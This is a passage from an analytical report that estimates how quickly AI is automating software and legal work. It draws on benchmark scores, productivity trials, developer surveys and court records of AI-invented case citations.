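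The 2.7-month doubling time comes from the same arithmetic. Among the best models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 with each tenfold increase in task length. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.33 tenfold increases a year, so task length at a given success rate grew about 22-fold a year, or doubled every 2.7 months. With METR's slope, the same yearly gain in success would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. If the curve were almost flat, a negligible gain in success would produce an enormous gain in length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

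*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also doesn't think that doubling the horizon doubles the degree of automation. Even if an AI system needs human help half as often, helping it will probably take more work each time because the failures are more complex.

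### From 60% to 95% at the study's pace

Going from 60% to 95% success means halving the failure rate three times, from 40% to 5%. In the study, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so this takes 6.6 to 8.4 years. The study's fitted curve gives a slightly shorter time, about 6.2 years, because the failure rate on that curve halves faster as it falls.

| Rise in success rate | If failures halve every 2.5 years | On the fitted curve |
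|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 12 months | 13 months |
| 70% to 80% | 18 months | 16 months |
| 80% to 90% | 30 months | 24 months |
| 90% to 95% | 30 months | 22 months |
| Total | 7.5 years | About 6.2 years |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% takes nearly as long as raising it from 80% to 90%, or just as long if the failure rate halves at regular intervals. The 93.75% review threshold in the earlier example falls between 90% and 95%.

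Counting from mid-2024, the fitted curve reaches 95% success on 1.5-hour tasks around mid-2030. For tasks of all lengths, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at minimally sufficient quality, and 78% to 91% at superior quality. An earlier version of the study projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* describes that version as covering over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. The later version has more than three times as many ratings, but the projections do not seem to have changed much.

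The projection assumes that the log-odds keep rising by the same amount each year and that the S-shaped curve still holds near the top. This is a long extrapolation, since success rates on most of the observed tasks were between 44% and 67%. A different curve gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. The projection also doesn't cover adoption. In Murray's article, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. The study gave AI all the information it needed, which may be hard for an employer to do.

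Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power and better algorithms may slow down. So far, the projection looks more likely to be too slow than too fast, because their newest models date from August 2025 and AI progress has sped up since. If the log-odds of success rose twice as fast from October 2025 onwards, the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks would reach 95% in early 2028 instead of mid-2030. But METR's evidence that progress doubled in speed comes from one company and mainly concerns well-specified tasks, so early 2028 is probably too soon for office work in general.

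### A smooth average can hide sudden changes

A rise in the average success rate from 60% to 70% could mean AI became ten percentage points more likely to succeed at every task. It could also mean one task in ten flipped from certain failure to certain success while the others stayed the same. The MIT study can't distinguish these possibilities because no model answered the same case more than once.

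METR ran each model several times on the same task, and the results look more like jumps than a gradual rise. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets of runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if the chance of success depended only on a task's length and each run were independent. So success may rise smoothly only when averaged across tasks. A worker who spends most of the day on one kind of task could still see AI go from useless to reliable between one model and the next.

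Differences between tasks also make it hard to tell why AI fails at long ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In METR's data, success rates fell more slowly than this on long tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that the risk probably declines during a task.

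*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the average risk of failure per hour can fall as tasks get longer even if the risk is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is then 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks and 36.5% on three-hour tasks. The average hourly risk falls because most attempts at hard tasks fail in the first hour, so the attempts that continue are mostly at easy tasks.

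Repeated runs can also help here, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's original data and, for the five best models, found evidence against a risk of failure that stays constant or declines as a task goes on. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and for METR's newer set of tasks the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. Nobody yet knows whether AI agents become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a job.

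The length of task an agent can do is even harder to estimate at high success rates. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give lengths that differ by a factor of 20 at 99% reliability.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about what happens as models get bigger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and which appear suddenly in models above a certain size. Scores stay at the level of random guessing as size increases, then rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples.

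Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a test asks for five-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises much faster, from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same models with smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, most of the jumps disappeared. They allowed that some could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

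Later work found some jumps that did not disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large multiple-choice tests over the course of training. Performance began to improve only once the models had become good enough at predicting text, and the turning point was the same on smoother measures.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that sudden and gradual change can coexist. Its experiments repeatedly trained small models, and larger ones with some parts reset, from different random starting points. Even with the same data and settings, some runs learned a skill and others didn't, with few in between. Bigger models were more likely to learn it. The average over many runs therefore rises smoothly with model size, but a lab that trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump.

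A pass-or-fail score can make smooth progress look sudden. This probably accounts for some of the steepness in METR's results, since METR turns partial scores into passes and failures. But the jump can be real for the person using the work. If a restaurant bill is useless unless every line is right, the number of usable bills rises sharply while the underlying skill improves only gradually. A smooth measure is better for work that has value even when incomplete, such as a half-finished analysis that still saves someone time.

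## How fast is software work being automated?

AI is automating writing code much faster than checking it. The best models now complete nearly all small, fully described programming tasks. But experienced developers would reject many changes that pass automatic tests, and trials that timed real work have found much smaller gains than one would expect from the test scores.

### From a few percent to 95%

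The best-known test of AI programming is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that solves the problem. The change must then pass a set of hidden tests, which check that it works and doesn't break anything else.

At first, the best models solved only a few percent of the problems in SWE-bench. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for fairness. The best score on this set had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June.

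OpenAI had stopped reporting these scores by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older model, could not solve reliably. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem required a function name that the description never mentioned, and the tests for another covered three bugs when the description mentioned only one. Every leading model that OpenAI tested had also seen some of the problems during training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the official fixes exactly when given a short hint.

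The flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500 problems. If they were impossible to solve without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model might solve a few by guessing, but memorization probably accounts for part of Fable 5's 95% score. But it is a poor explanation for most of the rise in scores since 2023, because older models probably trained on much of the same public code and still scored far lower.

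OpenAI instead recommended a harder test, described in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Top models scored about 23% at first, and Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026. OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken too.

### What maintainers reject

A change that passes the tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, the developers who decide whether to merge it into the shared code. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three SWE-bench projects, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the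 tests.

Some rejected changes did not fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. If poor style is the only fault, AI has still done most of the work, so its task share may be high even though the change counts as a failure. But the results were similar when METR also counted as successes the changes that maintainers considered more than 80% finished, so many of the rejected changes needed more than tidying.

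METR does not see this as a fundamental limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has turned this kind of review into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. To earn full marks, a change must solve the problem, break nothing, pass the project's formatting checks and follow its conventions. It must also leave unrelated code alone and include tests that would have caught the original problem. Some requirements are "blockers", which means a maintainer would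 refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for each requirement it meets.

Code can produce the right output without doing everything the maintainer asked. In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these longer warnings will get there.

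The table shows how two models did on three tests. Most of the scores come from The Decoder.

| Test | What a model has to do | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Pass hidden tests | – | 95.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Pass hidden tests on harder problems | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | Clear every blocker, then earn points for quality | 13.4% | 29.3% |

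The stricter standard explains only part of the gap between the last two rows, because the table also includes only FrontierCode's hardest tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% across all 150 tasks.

### Half marks on FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in the previous version, and more of its requirements concern thoroughness. For example, a thorough developer who is asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

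A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. If the changes that cleared every blocker earned 80% of the points on average, they would make up about 61% of all the changes.

The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply day to day. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original missed. And Cognition picked difficult tasks, so the score doesn't estimate how often AI succeeds at ordinary programming.

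Cognition attributes much of the remaining difficulty to requirements that users leave unstated. Developers expect a colleague to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and notice when a request would cause problems later. Most other benchmarks make their requirements explicit.

Models do much better when the description is complete. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI has to rebuild an existing program, matching its output exactly, without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The researchers estimate that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. All the models tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild the largest. The original programs are public, so the models may have memorized some of the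 code.

### Do developers work faster?

Test scores don't measure how much time AI saves, because that also depends on how long people spend giving instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the total time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

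The developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI could not inflate the results by changing what counted as a task. Earlier field studies found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or changes submitted for review. These counts can rise without more work getting done if AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces.

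Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

This result does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards, and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown, and they consider many of the causes specific to this setting. In an earlier experiment, developers using AI finished a simple, artificial task 56% faster. The more lasting finding is that experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

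METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | −39% | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast, first trial | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast, first trial | −24% | |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | |
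| Measured in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, but both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero. METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

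### Why the trial became hard to repeat

By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a trial that required them to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

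METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Timing tasks had become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they held back probably had larger gains too. But 12% is still modest, and the trial didn't measure how much larger the gains on the missing tasks were.

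METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the second trial is very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It also covers the tools of late 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better at programming.

### What developers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. They reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If the extra value came entirely from saved time, it would correspond to a task share of 29% to 50%.

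METR gives several reasons to doubt these estimates. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups differed, and value is not the same as speed, but the trial had shown that people easily overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

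Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could look at published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

People's behavior may be better evidence than their estimates. Developers turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI, so they clearly value it, but perhaps partly because it makes work more pleasant, which need not make them faster.

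### How much work do people hand over?

A developer can use AI on nearly every task and still check everything it does. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of its own engineers and researchers, based on a survey of 132 people, 53 interviews and 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the summary in *Let's Call It Pareto Engineering* (Goldsmith, 2026), staff used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work.

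The 59% covers any work in which Claude played a part, so a day-long job could count even if Claude only answered one question about it. It is therefore neither a task share nor a success rate. The figure for full delegation is closer to a success rate, but it also depends on whether people trust the result enough not to check it.

Anthropic's research automation index from September 2026 showed a similar gap between how much work Claude took part in and how much it led. But leading under human supervision is different from full delegation, so the two studies don't form a trend.

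Goldsmith argues that the gap will persist because the remaining work requires understanding a whole system and taking responsibility for the consequences. On this view, better models automate more of the easy work without reducing the effort needed for the hard work. Benchmark results are evidence that models are also improving at some of the hard work. FrontierCode 2.0 tests part of this understanding, such as spotting problems that nobody mentioned, and the score rose by nearly 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Goldsmith's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because a company still has to answer for a faulty product however good its AI is.

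### Defects and future reviewers

Developers may later spend some of the time AI saves them on repairing code. Goldsmith cites an analysis of 211 million changed lines of code by the software company GitClear. As AI tools spread, the share of copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. The share of changes that reorganise existing code fell from 25% in 2021 to under 10%, and the fraction of new code that developers rewrote within two weeks roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if developers were merging code that wasn't ready. But the trend alone does not show that AI caused the change, and developers may also rewrite code more often because AI has made rewriting easier.

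Goldsmith also worries about the supply of reviewers. Junior developers have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine work under supervision. If AI takes over that work, fewer people may become good enough to check what AI produces. Goldsmith notes that unemployment among recent American graduates has risen to nearly 6%, but that figure covers every field, so it is weak evidence about programmers.

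A shortage of reviewers would make checking more expensive, so firms would stop checking at a lower success rate. In the earlier example, where an uncaught error loses the firm 300 minutes, a 15-minute check gave a review threshold of 93.75%. If the shortage doubled the price of that check to the equivalent of 30 minutes, the threshold would fall to 87.5%, and the firm would accept up to twice as many errors.

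### Why AI's share of the code is a poor measure

Companies often describe their progress by the share of their code that AI writes. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and later said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it applied to many teams and not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the true figure at about 50% of merged code in the autumn of 2025. Counting every useful piece of code, including scripts that people run once and throw away, would have brought it closer to 90%. (Anthropic's figure for merged code passed 80% by May 2026.)

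AI's share of code depends on what you count, but it would be a poor measure even if everyone counted the same way. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day. If AI takes over 90 of those lines, its share is 90%, and the engineer saves the time those lines used to take, minus the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. If the engineer still writes all 100 lines and AI adds another 900, its share is also 90%, but the engineer saves no time and the benefit is whatever the extra lines are worth.

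The 900 lines may not be worth much. At METR, for instance, people have used AI to build a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. They would not have written this code by hand. Kwa considers a case in which such code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code, which would make the 900 lines worth 45 to 180 ordinary lines.

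Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code. One reader expected at least a fourfold gain, because developers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. But engineers also do a lot besides coding. If coding takes up half of the job and AI removes 90% of the coding time, AI has automated 45% of the job and output rises only 1.8-fold. A fourfold gain would require AI to help with the other half too, or to write a lot more useful code.

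The share of code that AI writes also stops being informative once it is high. In late 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the old level. Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025. If so, its share could not have doubled while output more than tripled. Most importantly, the share doesn't show how much of the AI-written code anyone still reads.

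### Where people can stop checking

Whether it is safe to skip review depends as much on the harm a mistake would do as on how good the AI is. In the example with a 60-minute task and a 15-minute check, even if half of the AI's results are wrong, checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does more harm than losing 90 minutes of work. A mistake in a script that someone runs once may waste a few minutes, while a mistake in a payment system can cost far more than the task itself.

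It is therefore probably no longer worth reading the code of throwaway scripts, rough prototypes and personal dashboards, even though AI still makes mistakes in them. People can usually see whether the result looks right, and can ask for another version if it doesn't.

People can also stop reading code when a computer can check all of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced that AI had taken 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can verify. Newsbricks reports that 1,000 agents did the work with minimal human help. A person still has to confirm that the program states the right theorem, but the computer checks every step of the proof. Small programs with a complete description and thorough tests can be checked almost as fully.

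Large, repetitive conversions of existing code are probably near the threshold as well, because developers can compare the program's behaviour before and after. In June, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line codebase in a day. Stripe estimated that the work would have taken a team over two months by hand. A full human review could use up much of the time saved, so companies have a strong reason to rely on tests and review only samples of the code.

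Most changes to important shared code have not passed the threshold. Tests miss too many of the faults that maintainers care about, and those faults can spread as other developers build on the code. Security fixes, changes to live databases and the design of large systems are even further from the threshold, because errors in them can be very expensive and may stay hidden for months. People also still have to decide what to build, and tests can't check whether they chose the right thing.

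AI may take over some of this checking too. While auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, an AI agent found a security hole in code from one of the open-source projects. A person confirmed it, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. If AI reviewers became reliable, companies could stop reading many changes themselves, even if the AI that writes the code had not yet reached the success rate they now need. But a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same errors, so companies would first have to measure how often that happens.

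## How fast is legal work being automated?

AI can now search, draft and review legal documents much faster than lawyers, and on some tests more accurately. But it still gets at least one important detail wrong in most complex assignments, and courts expect a lawyer to check everything it contributes to a filing.

In the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, which tested models released up to August 2025, law had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families, at 49.8%. The next-lowest family was at 54.8%, and the overall rate was 60%. The legal figure comes from only 600 ratings, so its margin of error is at least four points either way. Task length doesn't explain the low score, because computing and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average, compared with about 10 for legal tasks, and had a higher success rate of 55.6%.

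Errors come to light in very different ways depending on the legal task.

| Task | What AI does now | How an error usually comes to light | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Finds and explains statutes and past cases | The opponent or the judge looks up the source | A lost argument or a penalty |
| Document review | Finds relevant passages and gaps in the evidence | Often it never does | Missed evidence or a wrong judgment |
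| Contract drafting | Writes first drafts | The parties fall out, perhaps years later | Whatever the faulty clause was worth |
| Litigation drafting | Writes briefs and letters | The opponent or the judge objects | A penalty or the whole case |
| Advice | Answers questions and explains the law | The client acts on it and loses | The client's loss and a negligence claim |
| Court appearance | Helps people prepare | The judge or the opponent notices at once | A lost hearing |

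### Faster work, then better work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Later models improved quality too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. The study had 127 students do six assignments each (LawSites, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025), two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Law Quadrangle, 2025). With AI, students did better work on four of the six assignments and were more productive on five, with significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. If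 all of that gain came from saved time, AI was doing between 33% and 57% of the work.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 successor study with about 100 students. One group used AI to summarise a legal rule from a set of sources. Its summaries were 50% to 70% better than those of the group working without AI, and it finished sooner. Both groups then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem, and the students who had used AI earlier still did better. Finally, everyone used AI to revise the second memo. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

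Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that the students had only 20 minutes for the revision and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had replaced by the time the results came out. Newer models should make fewer bad suggestions, but a lawyer in a hurry could still accept the ones they make. All three trials tested law students on well-defined assignments, so they don't measure how much time practising lawyers save on real cases.

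### Research that is mostly right

By July 2025, AI products were already outscoring lawyers on average in a test of legal research. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, four AI products and lawyers from one firm answered the same 200 questions about American law. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers took an average of 25 minutes per question, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, while the AI products took less than five.

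Lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, mostly where context or judgement mattered. The comparison may slightly overstate how well the products perform, because their makers volunteered for the test and could withdraw before publication. Lawyers also wrote shorter answers, and may have lost points for leaving out details the graders expected.

These scores include partial credit, which can hide serious errors. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it contains every element that legal experts consider essential, an average of about nine per question. One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage firm that leases two refrigerated trailers. Both break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the firm wants to stop paying the company that financed them. An answer that is right about almost everything but overlooks the special rules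 for finance leases could lead the firm to break its contract.

On 5 November 2026, the best model on this test, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 55.8% of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, got 20.7%. That 35-point gain in well under a year is much faster than the 8 to 10 points a year in the MIT study, although the two tests grade very differently.

Averaged across all the models, success rates ranged from 49% in health law to 16% in family law. Every model did worse on questions that require reconciling several sources, for instance when courts disagree. By contrast, the best models get 88.6% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a set of much shorter legal tasks.

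### Contracts and advice

AI has also caught up with lawyers at writing first drafts of contracts. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test of 13 AI tools on 30 drafting tasks. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best lawyer, a difference of one draft out of 30. Lawyers averaged 56.7%, so their first drafts need checking too.

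The best evidence on legal advice comes from the teaching of contract law. Stanford University (2026) reports that law professors wrote 40 questions a contract-law student might ask, answered them, and judged answers without knowing whether AI or a colleague had written them. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor.

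The Stanford test is strong evidence that AI can explain contract law, but weaker evidence that it can advise a client on its own, because a student's question usually contains all the facts needed to answer it. A client may leave out the most important fact, and a good lawyer has to ask for it.

### Document review

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who defend the poor in American courts. The interviewees thought AI was most promising for evidence review, where they wanted help with large volumes of digital records, and least suited to courtroom work and defence strategy.

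Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured what AI can add to the review of default judgment requests in Los Angeles debt cases. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Court staff first have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as proof that the company owns the debt. They have about four minutes per case, and the average file is 55 pages.

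The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had decided by default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct first. Only 6% of people sued over debts in this court respond, so there is usually no opponent to point out such mistakes.

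The team then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, the assistant made reviewers 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. On requirements that take a lot of searching, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. Measured by time saved, AI's share of the task was only about a quarter, because people still made every decision. The assistant might help more in a real court, where staff have less time and fewer resources than the students had.

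How much time AI saves depends on the kind of help it gives. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which AI highlighting made students 30% faster at working with legal complaints, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. A careful reader has to check a summary against the whole document, but can read highlighted passages directly in the original text.

### Whole legal assignments

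In the hardest tests, an AI agent gets a folder of documents and must produce finished legal work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released one such test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, in May 2026. Each task has a list of criteria covering facts, conclusions, citations and structure, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks at a cost of about $50 each.

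Six months later, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27.1% of the tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ran the test on 120 unpublished tasks and gives results as of 19 November. Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes and $10.55 per task. Muse Ember passed 25% for 12 cents per task, so the price of running AI is no longer much of an obstacle. Part of the improvement since May may come from changes to the test, because Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet and Vals AI fixed several problems in the software that runs the agents.

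Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria. Its pass rate on whole tasks was much lower because, as in the earlier example of a ten-step job, one mistake ruins the result. If the criteria were independent, the two figures would fit a task with about 35 of them, since 0.963 to the power of 35 is 27%. The same formula predicts that GPT-6.2 Astra, which met 94.6% of the criteria, would pass 14% of the tasks, and it actually passed 16%. The formula suggests how the pass rate might rise with further progress.

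| Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|
| 94.6% | 14% |
| 96.3% | 27% |
| 98% | 49% |
| 99% | 70% |
| 99.5% | 84% |

Getting from 96.3% to 99% of the criteria would therefore raise the success rate from 27% to 70%.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes the test very sensitive to grading mistakes. Two older AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, do all the grading. If they wrongly failed 1% of the criteria at random, even a perfect agent would pass only 70% of the tasks. The ranking is also puzzling, because Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5% of the tasks even though it shares the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test may partly measure something narrower than legal ability, such as how well a model's habits suit Harvey's criteria.

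A failed draft that meets 96% of the criteria may still save a lawyer a lot of work, but the lawyer doesn't know which criteria it misses and may have to read much of the folder to find out.

### Invented cases

Language models sometimes invent court decisions that look real, and some lawyers have cited them in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions on the list in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the list, reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

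American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be a little over twice the 2025 total, compared with a fifteenfold rise from 2024 to 2025. These counts don't show how often AI makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases go unnoticed.

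The fines are usually small. Among the 158 American cases with a fine or an award of legal fees against a lawyer's side, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Other consequences can be much worse. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations personally. After the lawyer filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against the client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations.

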